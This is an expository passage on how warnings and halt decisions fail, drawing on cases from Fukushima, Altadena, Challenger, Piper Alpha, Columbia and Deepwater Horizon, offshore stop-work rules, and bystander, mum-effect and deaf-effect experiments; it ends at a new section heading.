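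Hatamura's committee thought that the plume's forecast direction alone would have helped towns choose when and which way to move people. The Diet commission thought that, without release data, the forecasts were too uncertain to have guided the first evacuation orders. Both views are plausible. On the first night, officials needed an order that they could issue quickly and that would work in any wind, and a circular evacuation zone met both needs. Four days later, even a rough map would have given Namie's mayor a reason to choose somewhere other than Tsushima. But none of the agencies that held the maps thought it was its job to send them to mayors.

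On 12 March, workers ran short of fresh water for reactor 1, and at 7:04 p.m. they started pumping in seawater, as the industry minister had already ordered. In Prime Minister Kan's office, officials were still discussing whether this might restart a nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's liaison there, Ichiro Takekuro, telephoned the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because Kan had not yet agreed. TEPCO's headquarters supported Takekuro. Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then announced a halt over the video link to headquarters.

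Kan had not ordered anyone to stop. Takekuro had treated an unfinished consultation as a veto, and headquarters did not question it. Most of the fuel in reactor 1 had already melted, so an hour's pause would probably have made little difference, but nobody knew that at the time. Yoshida, who ran the plant, was right to keep cooling the reactor, but he should not have had to deceive headquarters to do so. The Diet commission criticised the prime minister's office for intervening directly in the plant's work.

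On 16 March the NRC advised Americans within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant to leave. Japan was then evacuating people within 20 kilometres and telling those between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. The NRC had applied American dose guides to pessimistic computer projections, partly because its leaders believed that a pool of used fuel at reactor 4 had lost its water. Later inspections showed that it still held water. The advice went far beyond the ten miles for which American plants prepare evacuations, since planning out to 50 miles under the eCFR rule concerns food.

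Even with the same estimate of the danger, the two governments might have given different advice. A circle with a radius of 80 kilometres has 16 times the area of one with a radius of 20, and about two million people lived inside the larger circle. Moving them through a region just devastated by an earthquake and tsunami would itself have caused deaths. The United States was advising relatively few people, most of whom could find their own way out. Japanese residents could not easily have known these reasons when they heard that Americans at 70 kilometres should leave but that they themselves could stay.

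### Western Altadena, January 2025

Fires give less warning than most reactor accidents, and an American county has no operator legally required to recommend an evacuation within minutes. On the evening of 7 January 2025, the Eaton fire broke out in the mountains above Altadena, a community north-east of Los Angeles. Fire commanders judged which areas were in danger, sheriff's deputies helped clear the streets, and the county's Office of Emergency Management sent phone alerts when the commanders asked for them. By 7:55 p.m. the county had issued orders and warnings as far west as Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through the town. The order for neighbourhoods west of the avenue went out at about 3:25 a.m. Jarvie (2025) reported in the Los Angeles Times that all 17 deaths officials had confirmed by then were in western Altadena.

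McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), commissioned by the county's supervisors, found the county's policies unclear and contradictory about who could decide on evacuation warnings and orders. The consultants also pointed to poor training, incompatible technology and a staff shortage, and did not trace the late alerts to any one failure. The emergency office had 37 full-time employees, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies.

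A second firm, Citygate Associates, examined the western order at the fire department's request, and its findings appear in Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). Commanders recognised at about 2:18 a.m. that the fire was spreading into north-western Altadena and began choosing zones to evacuate. The emergency office's representative passed the zones to its operations centre at around 3:00, and the orders were out by 3:25. The process took about 67 minutes, more than four times as long as a reactor operator has to notify officials after declaring an emergency.

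The fire had reached western Altadena well before 2:18 a.m. Los Angeles County's *Eaton Fire Synopsis of Findings and Timeline* puts the first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue at 12:55 a.m. Residents had been calling since 10:50 p.m. to report fire there. The county discounts those early calls because inspectors later found no damaged buildings at the addresses, but a tree or hedge could have burned without damaging a building. High winds had grounded every aircraft, and commanders were concentrating on the eastern side, where houses were already burning.

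Confusion over who could give the order can therefore explain at most the last 67 minutes of the delay, and according to Citygate that time was spent choosing zones and relaying them. The earlier, longer delay happened because nobody in command knew that the west was burning. The county in effect had no recommender that night. Citygate recommends that in future a specialist with no command duties should watch the fire's spread, advise commanders when their strategy is failing, and identify the necessary alerts well ahead.

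One firefighter may have tried to fill that role. The original McChrystal review said fire staff recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders should cover the foothills from Altadena west to La Cañada. The commanders did not remember this. Citygate then found text messages from 11:30 and 11:32 p.m. that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, east of Altadena. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) amended the account to include them. The texts weaken the fire staff's recollection but do not settle whether it is accurate, because they followed a phone call and the amendment gives no recording of it. They also show that the person recommending the two zones did not know what the commanders had already decided, since both zones had been under evacuation orders since 11:08.

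Citygate concluded that the commanders could not reasonably have ordered the evacuation sooner. A residents' group called this conclusion "deflection without accountability", according to *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026). Citygate makes a reasonable case about the mandatory order, given what the commanders could see, but a weaker one about warnings. An evacuation warning is only a request to get ready, so even a small chance of fire justifies one under the cost-loss rule. Citygate notes that in January 2025 the county had no policy of warning zones next to those under evacuation orders. Under the nuclear guidance, by contrast, the first announcement includes instructions for everyone in the ten-mile zone, even if only to follow the news and prepare. The same practice in Altadena could have alerted people west of Lake Avenue on the evening of 7 January.

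At a news conference on the first review, the sheriff and the fire chief said their departments would be better prepared if the fires happened again, but also stressed how extreme the fires had been, according to PBS SoCal's *After-action report finds outdated, unclear and contradictory alerts hampered Eaton fire evacuations*. The consultants had recommended changing the County Code to make clear who decides on warnings and orders. In December, Los Angeles County's *Implementing After-Action Report Recommendations for the January 2025 Eaton and Palisades Fires* (2025) responded with a progress report and a chart of roles and responsibilities that the county would phase in over three years. Jarvie writes that a review of the 2018 Woolsey fire, which burned 1,100 structures, had already found "no clear, single, comprehensive voice" on evacuations.

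## Engineers, managers and the right to stop work, 1986 to 2013

In Altadena, nobody in command recognised that the western neighbourhoods needed evacuating until fire had reached them. The engineers responsible for the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, by contrast, warned of the danger on the evening before its launch on 28 January 1986, but the officials who could have postponed the launch never heard their advice. Hot gas leaked from a joint in one booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

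### Challenger: engineers asked to prove danger

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, made the space shuttle's boosters in segments and sealed the joints between them with rubber O-rings. Rubber stiffens in the cold and is slow to fill gaps. Since 1982, NASA had classed the seals as parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), soot had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time.

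The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from people on both sides of the telephone calls. At 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers first spoke to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle project, thought the engineers were recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were raising questions for the right people to look into. Lovingood suggested alerting the managers above Marshall, but Reinartz decided not to.

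On the second call, which began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, clearly recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, supported him. Their evidence had a weakness, because a launch at 75°F had also let some soot through. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that the cold launch had left far more soot, but he could not quantify the risk when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, also disagreed, and later told the commission that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not have been able to fly under it until April.

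Thiokol's team asked to leave the call for five minutes and was away for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, using sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Psychologists have since studied this kind of silence in experiments.

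Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening the company's managers instead tried to prove that the seals would fail, and they could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on the fatal flight, so no one could have proved that they would all fail.

NASA's managers were asking for much more evidence than the cost-loss rule required. Suppose a short wait for warmer weather would have cost $1 million, and losing the shuttle and its crew $2 billion. Waiting was then worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above 1/2,000, or 0.05%. Mulloy was weighing a more expensive step, a standing limit that might ground the shuttle until April. If that cost $200 million, the threshold would be 10%, and asking for stronger evidence would be more reasonable. But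 NASA could have postponed one launch and argued about the standing limit afterwards.

Mulloy had some contrary evidence, including two tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F. When the astronaut Sally Ride asked, he conceded that these used a test device, not an actual booster joint. The commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to tell senior officials. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

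At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, who was in the chain of officials deciding on the launch. They discussed rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters, but Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He considered the dispute a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. Aldrich also did not know that Mulloy had restricted launches in 1985 because of the seals and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

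Everyone on the calls knew that officials above Marshall could postpone the launch. But NASA let Reinartz and Mulloy judge whether a dispute was over, and therefore whether those officials needed to hear about it.

### Piper Alpha: waiting for permission

The American company Occidental operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, leaking fuel exploded, wrecking the control room and starting an oil fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

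Two neighbouring platforms, Texaco's Tartan and Occidental's Claymore, sent oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, explain that a shutdown valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so the neighbours' oil flowed back towards the burning platform and out through a broken pipe. The oil burned in a pool around the platform's gas pipes. The gas pipe from Tartan burst first, at about 10:20. Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 10:40, and Claymore at about 11.

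The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises the public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen. According to this summary, the managers of the other platforms knew that Piper Alpha had a problem but not how serious it was, and they assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. The explosion had cut off Piper Alpha's communications, so its crew could not tell them. The National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), the record of a workshop on offshore safety, includes a more specific account from Steve Rae, an electrician who survived the disaster. He said Claymore's manager had chosen to wait for permission from Occidental's emergency centre on shore.

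A British law of 1971 required every offshore installation to have a registered manager in charge, so Claymore's manager probably did not need permission. Parliament had passed the law after an inquiry into the 1965 collapse of another rig, the Sea Gem, called for an "unquestioned authority" on each one. But the managers had not been trained to respond to an emergency on someone else's platform.

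The delay probably made the fire worse, though it is uncertain by how much. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference. They reject the idea that shutting off the gas faster could have averted the disaster, because the neighbouring platforms could not have burned off enough gas in time. The managers of Tartan and Claymore apparently learned of the fire shortly before 10:20, which was too late to save the first gas pipe even if they had acted at once. Stopping the oil then might still have reduced the fire and smoke before the other two gas pipes burst, at about 10:50 and 11:20.

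Smoke killed 109 of the victims. At least 81 men were sheltering in the living quarters, waiting for instructions that Piper Alpha's manager never gave. According to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates, Cullen concluded that far fewer might have died there if someone had told them to escape by any means they could. The failure to order an escape from Piper Alpha therefore probably led to more deaths than the delay on Claymore and Tartan.

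An oil platform can resume production after a needless halt, so its manager can reasonably act on weak evidence. The companies could have agreed in advance that each platform would stop production whenever it lost contact with a neighbouring platform that was on fire. Claymore's manager would then have had no reason to call the shore before stopping.

### Columbia: three requests for pictures

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the film did not show whether the wing was damaged. When Columbia returned to the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing where the foam had damaged it, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

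In its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, asked a shuttle manager for military pictures the day after launch. The following week, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance called another NASA manager with a similar request. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the foam strike, emailed a request to his superiors in engineering.

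NASA staff had begun asking the military for the pictures when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, heard about it and asked who required them. She found nobody who claimed a formal requirement, and NASA withdrew the request. Rocha's team wanted the pictures, but it had asked through the engineering department rather than the managers running the flight, and Ham's inquiries did not reach the team.

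The engineers were then in much the same position as Thiokol's had been in 1986. They needed pictures to show that the damage was probably serious, but they had to show this before they could get the pictures. Taking them would have required little effort compared with the harm of losing a shuttle, so it was worthwhile even if serious damage was unlikely, provided that NASA could have done something about it. The board had NASA work out whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have reached the crew before their supplies ran out in mid-February. NASA found that it might have, at considerable risk, if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

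Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had also kept it from accepting images offered by the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, as Furniss reported in Flight International. Nobody knows whether the pictures would have changed the outcome, but Gehman said the board was "not quite so happy" with how NASA had made the decision.

The board wanted NASA to give technical decisions to an independent engineering authority. This authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, according to the list of duties that Spaceflight Now reproduced. Only the authority could grant waivers, so a manager in Mulloy's position could no longer lift a restriction to keep flights on time. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility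 for schedule or program cost", in the board's words as quoted by NASA. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick that the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins". NASA also reviewed how the findings applied elsewhere in the agency. *Organizational Structure*, a chapter of that review, found that NASA's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

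NASA had set up a version of this authority by June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery. Foam might break off from parts of the tank that NASA had not yet redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted the decision, partly because the crew of a damaged shuttle could take refuge on the International Space Station. Discovery flew safely in July.

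The reform had corrected one failure of 1986, because this time the objections reached the person making the decision and went on record. But NASA's most senior engineer and its safety chief could still only recommend a halt. Discovery's safe return does not settle whether Griffin was right, because a launch with a 1% chance of disaster would end safely 99 times in 100.

The shuttle's later record is not much better as a test of the reform. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed Columbia. If the risk per flight had stayed at 2/113, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 67%. NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting every shuttle in orbit, so even if the risk did fall, the record would not show that the independent authority was the cause.

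### Deepwater Horizon: two commanders

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst up from a well the rig was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. The rig's emergency disconnect system was supposed to seal the well and detach the rig.

Transocean had divided command of the rig between an installation manager, who ran it during drilling, and the captain, who took over when it moved or had an emergency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010). The blowout happened while the rig was attached to a well, so someone had to recognise the emergency and hand over command during it. A Transocean manager named Johnson replied "I never gave it much thought" when the chairman of a hearing pressed the importance of knowing who was in charge at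 such a moment.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) partly blamed the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the Deepwater Horizon rig. According to Professional Mariner, officials there had listed the rig as self-propelled rather than as a vessel that holds its position with thrusters. This "clerical error" allowed Transocean to have two commanders on the rig. The final federal report found "command confusion" at the critical point when the crew tried to disconnect from the well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds* (2011).

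The Coast Guard found only that the confusion may have delayed the attempt to disconnect. Its report also called the captain's reaction questionable, according to the Portland Press Herald. A crew member pressed the disconnect button about seven minutes after the first explosion, but it did not work, probably because the explosion had already damaged the cables to the equipment on the seabed. The federal report also found that the drill pipe had buckled out of reach of the blades meant to cut it. A single commander who gave the order to disconnect a few minutes sooner, but still after the explosion, would therefore probably not have saved the rig. The crew had a better chance in the minutes before the explosion, when drilling fluid was already coming up on to the rig and they were trying to control the well by other means.

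### Stopping and restarting work under the 2013 rules

The US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, addressed both problems in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Every operator must give its workers stop-work authority, which lets any of them halt a dangerous task without prior approval. It must also define who holds "ultimate work authority" at any given time, meaning the final say over safety and operations on a facility, as Occupational Health & Safety's *SEMS II Rule Mandates Stop Work Authority* (2013) reported.

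Stop-work authority belongs to everyone on the facility, including contractors. CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or refuse a task when there is an imminent danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

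Suppose a contractor's deckhand sees a crane swinging pipe over people who do not know it is there, and calls a stop. Under sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of the offshore regulations in the eCFR, the crane operator must obey immediately, even if the deckhand is junior. The person in charge of the lift makes sure that it stops safely, for example by lowering the pipe onto a clear part of the deck. Only the holder of ultimate work authority may let the lift resume, after determining that the danger has passed or never existed, and someone must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

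The operator chooses who holds ultimate work authority and must make sure everyone knows who that is, including when the authority changes hands. If several facilities are attached or working close together, one person must hold authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action seems most effective. These rules directly address the divided command on the Deepwater Horizon. They would help less in a case like Piper Alpha's, where the platforms shared pipelines but stood miles apart.

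Most stops last only as long as it takes to clear a deck or check a valve, so letting any one worker call them causes little delay. But a single person can also restart the work, and that person is usually responsible for getting it done. The nuclear guidance is stricter on this point because it calls for wide consultation before standing down. Offshore, a manager may overrule the worker within minutes. The written record is then important, and so is the worker's right under the same rules to report unsafe conditions to the regulator.

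### Why workers may not use the right

The rules do not require operators to report each stop to the regulator, so they produce no national count of how often workers use the right. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because a rig with no stops in a year might be very safe, or its crew might be afraid to speak up.

BP and Transocean had told workers before 2010 that they could stop an unsafe job, so the right was not new to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The crew missed their most important chance to use it earlier on the evening of the blowout, when they and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. They probably kept working because they thought the job was safe, not because they feared reprisals.

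In the North Sea, fear of reprisals became a political issue after Piper Alpha. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1991), the Labour MP Chris Mullin said that contract workers lived in fear of having "not required back" put on their files if they asked about safety. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, promised to deal with any proven case and asked for evidence, which he thought somebody must have if the allegations were true. But the lack of proven cases was weak evidence that reprisals were rare, because a contractor who came forward might lose the next job for doing so, and an employer could decline to rehire someone without giving a reason.

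Research from the period suggests reasons for silence but measures it less well. Tombs (1990) argued that companies treated people without managerial authority as outsiders with no legitimate say in safety. Whyte (1995) described a pilot study of how offshore workers experienced the new safety regime and called its findings tentative.

Members of Parliament also disagreed about what would protect workers who spoke up. Gavin Strang, another Labour MP, argued that a safety representative with a trade union's backing would have more power when it mattered. Wakeham preferred representatives elected by the whole workforce, because many offshore workers did not belong to a union. Cullen had thought union appointments "could be of some benefit", but advised against replacing the elected system, which the government was due to review after its first two years.

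## Experiments on why warnings are withheld, softened or ignored

Offshore workers have had a formal right to stop dangerous work since 2013, but there is no good count of how often fear or doubt keeps them from using it. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this hesitation by staging emergencies and business decisions. They change one thing at a time, such as how many people are present or whose job it is to give the warning. Most of their participants have been students making a single decision within minutes, so the results are better evidence about individuals than about companies or agencies.

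### A seizure heard over an intercom

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested whether people are slower to report an emergency when they believe others know about it too. Each of 72 New York University students sat alone in a room and joined a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter claimed not to be listening. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. Some students believed that only they could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four more people were listening.

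By the time the victim's microphone went dead, about two minutes into the final speech, 85% of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four others. The three groups took an average of 52, 93 and 166 seconds to respond, respectively. Nobody who had waited three minutes went on to report the seizure, although the experimenters allowed six. The first and last groups had only 13 students each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

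Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Someone who knows that others are listening shares with them the duty to act and any blame for not acting, and can assume that one of them has already gone for help.

A larger group also has more people who might act. If each of *n* listeners reports with probability *P*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. The formula gives almost the same answer for each group when *P* is the share of listeners who had reported by the time the microphone went dead.

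| People listening | Chance that each reports | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The extra listeners therefore did not make help more likely, and they delayed it. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. Similarly, a company that sends a safety warning to five managers without saying who must respond may be no safer than one that sends it to a single manager, and may respond more slowly.

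The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided rather than resolved to do nothing. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that the other listeners had not affected them, but the results contradict this. An accident inquiry that asks witnesses why they kept quiet could miss the influence of other people, because the witnesses may not be aware of it.

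The students could not hear how anyone else was reacting, whereas people in a meeting can, so their reactions affect one another. At the end of the last conference call before the Challenger launch, engineers who had argued for a delay could hear that nobody else was objecting to their managers' reversal.

### Clear and ambiguous dangers

Later experiments usually found a smaller effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, if half of people would help when alone, roughly 36% would help with others present. The effect was weaker when the bystanders knew one another and in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and with less doubt.

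In an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, reported in The Psychologist, participants could help a woman when a man became violent towards her. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with only 6% of those sitting with someone who posed as another participant. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%, so the other person's presence made much less difference. The hazards that safety staff report are often more like the milder case, because an odd test result or a soot mark on a seal can have a harmless explanation.

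In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues found more hopeful results in street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, in north-west England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The researchers also note that later research has questioned the story that inspired Darley and Latané, in which 38 witnesses watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and did nothing.

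These findings are compatible with the experiments. On average, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so a typical individual did nothing even though the victim usually got help. But Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture, or comforting the victim, as an intervention, so their figure for how often bystanders intervened is not the share of conflicts that bystanders ended. They also left out accidents, and most people understand a fight more easily than a machine fault.

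Camera footage and experiments give different results on how danger affects bystanders. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of this research, reports that in real incidents the level of danger did not affect whether bystanders intervened. Almost all the conflicts in the recordings were easy to recognise as conflicts, so we may learn little from them about how people react when they are unsure whether anything is wrong.

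### The escalator at Davis station

The camera study left out accidents like the escalator death at Davis station in February 2026, where no rider pressed the marked stop button. Braddish reported in *Escalator accident* that more than a dozen people walked past the trapped man, Steven McCluskey. According to Perez, two people pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

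If each of the 12 passers-by had independently had a 31% chance of acting, the rate in Darley and Latané's largest group, the chance that none of them would act would have been about 1%. One case cannot show whether these riders were much less likely to act than the students, or whether this was a rare run of failures that became news because it was rare. Unlike the students, the riders passed one after another, and some may have seen nobody else there to share the responsibility.

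The two riders who pulled at McCluskey recognised that he needed help and tried to give it, but the escalator kept running. Philpot and colleagues might well have counted their effort as an intervention if it had happened in a street fight. The riders needed to think of the stop button more than they needed encouragement to get involved.

WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider who stopped the same escalator in July was just ahead of the person whose clothing had caught. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the transit authority praised the rider and repeated that "any member of the public can stop an escalator". That statement is more useful to a hesitant rider than a general appeal to help, because it specifies the action and who may take it.

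### Employees who keep bad news to themselves

An employee who discovers that a project is failing usually has more time to act than a passer-by who sees an emergency, but more to lose by speaking. Researchers call the reluctance to report bad news the mum effect. Smith, Keil and Depledge tested it in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), using an experiment about a troubled software project. They varied how much damage would follow if the participant stayed silent and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. They also distinguished between reporting inside the organisation and going outside it.

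Experiments of this kind treat reporting as three steps. An employee judges whether somebody ought to report the problem, then whether that responsibility is their own, and finally whether to report it. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly and confirmed the link between the first two steps, but only for reports inside the organisation. People who thought the project was riskier were not reliably more likely to think that somebody ought to report it. A trigger could avoid this problem by requiring a report whatever the employee thinks of the risk.

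The last step gave opposite results in the two experiments. In the 2001 experiment, people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, but in the replication they were more reluctant. Perhaps they doubted that their own managers would act, but that is a guess. Until someone explains the reversal, a company cannot assume that staff who feel responsible will report concerns to their managers, and it would be wise to give them another way to report them.

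Who is at fault also affects whether people report a problem. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, found that employees could be more willing to report a problem to their own managers when an outside supplier was at fault, provided that the supplier could not hide it completely. Stressing that little time remained to fix the defects also increased willingness, though only indirectly. The finding about fault gives some support for having safety staff who do not build the product, because they would not be reporting their own mistakes. However, unlike the employees in the experiment, they still share an employer with the people they report on.

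### Managers who hear a warning and carry on

The deaf effect is the corresponding failure by the recipient, who ignores the warning. Keil and Robey named it in 1999 after interviewing auditors whose warnings about failing computer projects had been ignored or had led to them losing their jobs. The experiments most useful for deciding who should recommend a halt varied whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job.

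In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) had 105 undergraduates play a project leader under pressure from management to put a new system into service. After reading a report of serious problems, they chose whether to launch the system or hold it for more testing. They took the report more seriously when its writer was credible and had been assigned to report on projects, and those who took it seriously were more willing to wait. In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) also found that people tended to ignore messengers who lacked credibility or an assigned role. Cuellar worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

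Naming a recommender may therefore help by making one person responsible for speaking and others more willing to listen to that person. It could also make them less willing to listen to anyone else. Rodney Rocha's request for pictures of the damaged shuttle Columbia came from the engineers who needed them, but it went through the wrong department.

Managers may ignore even a credible messenger with a formal role if they regard the messenger as an enemy. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) varied this relationship in *Collaborative partner or opponent* and found that managers were more likely to heed an auditor they saw as a partner. The pattern held for both students and practitioners.

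A later experiment, *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, tested whether support from top management could make up for a bad relationship between internal auditors and managers. The participants were postgraduate accounting students in Belgium, 78 of whom gave usable answers. Each played a senior vice-president at an insurance company that stood to gain €60 million by being first to offer customers a complete online record of their pensions. An internal auditor, Mr Johnson, reported serious weaknesses in the testing and advised against continuing as planned. Some students read that managers trusted Johnson as a partner, while others read that managers saw him as a policeman who embarrassed project owners. The students also read either that the executive board personally followed up on auditors' recommendations or that it ignored them.

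The board's support for the auditor made no difference on average. Whether the auditor was seen as a partner or an opponent made a large difference. The statistical model explained 28% of the variation in the decisions with this factor included, up from 12% without it. Support appeared to help an auditor seen as an opponent and to hurt one seen as a partner, though the evidence that it hurt is weak because only about 20 students read each version. Still, the main finding gives companies reason to doubt that a reporting line to the board is enough by itself.

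The wording of the advice can also matter. In *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, some students read that most other project owners in the company changed course in such circumstances. This made them less likely to continue the project if they saw Johnson, the auditor, as a partner, but had no clear effect if they saw him as an opponent. The analysis dropped 44 of 147 students because they did not correctly recall whether the message had mentioned other project owners, and the overall effect was only just significant in a one-sided test. A real auditor could say this only if it were true, and there may be no record of what other managers did about a new kind of hazard.

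### From a student's decision to a board's

Continuing the pension project was not necessarily a mistake. The company would gain nothing if the system was late, and the students had no figure for the chance that it would fail, so they could not use the cost-loss rule to decide. The experiments show that people reached different decisions about the same project depending on who gave the warning, but not which decisions were wrong.

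Johnson was also always right about the weak testing, so the researchers measured how readily people followed a warning but did not test whether they could tell a sound warning from a false one. A good relationship with the messenger might make managers follow false warnings as well as sound ones. At Three Mile Island, the governor's doubts about an adviser's standing helped to prevent a needless evacuation. An organisation that wants its managers to heed warnings more often therefore also needs a way to check those warnings.

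The size of the effects in the experiment on board support is a poor guide to how often boards or regulators ignore warnings. The participants were students with about three months' work experience on average, who took part in the last 20 minutes of a class. They decided alone and risked nothing, whereas directors hear one another's views and may have approved the project themselves. A regulator may need legal grounds for a halt, and may have to defend it in court.

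These experiments also removed options that people have when a decision takes weeks. Johnson's report arrived once, in fixed words. A real auditor might have softened it beforehand to keep the manager's goodwill, or come back later with better evidence. *Partners or opponents* (2019) used case studies of real projects to examine what auditors did after managers ignored them, and how this changed the relationship. Case studies separate causes less cleanly than experiments do, but they can follow a dispute past the first refusal. An auditor who keeps objecting may become an opponent and then find the next warning harder to deliver.

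*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an experiment in which people found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when communication went only one way. When the investigator and the whistleblower could have a short written exchange, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A company that accepts anonymous safety warnings should therefore let the recipient ask the whistleblower questions, which would also help expose false alarms.

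## Halting trials, drugs and aircraft, 1989 to 2019

The managers in those experiments could read the auditor's evidence before deciding whether to act on it. In a clinical trial, a committee may recommend a halt using results that the company running the trial may not see. For drugs already on sale, one office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises and another decides. At the FAA, the aviation regulator, engineers can advise grounding an aircraft, but senior officials decide.

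### Committees that see the results first

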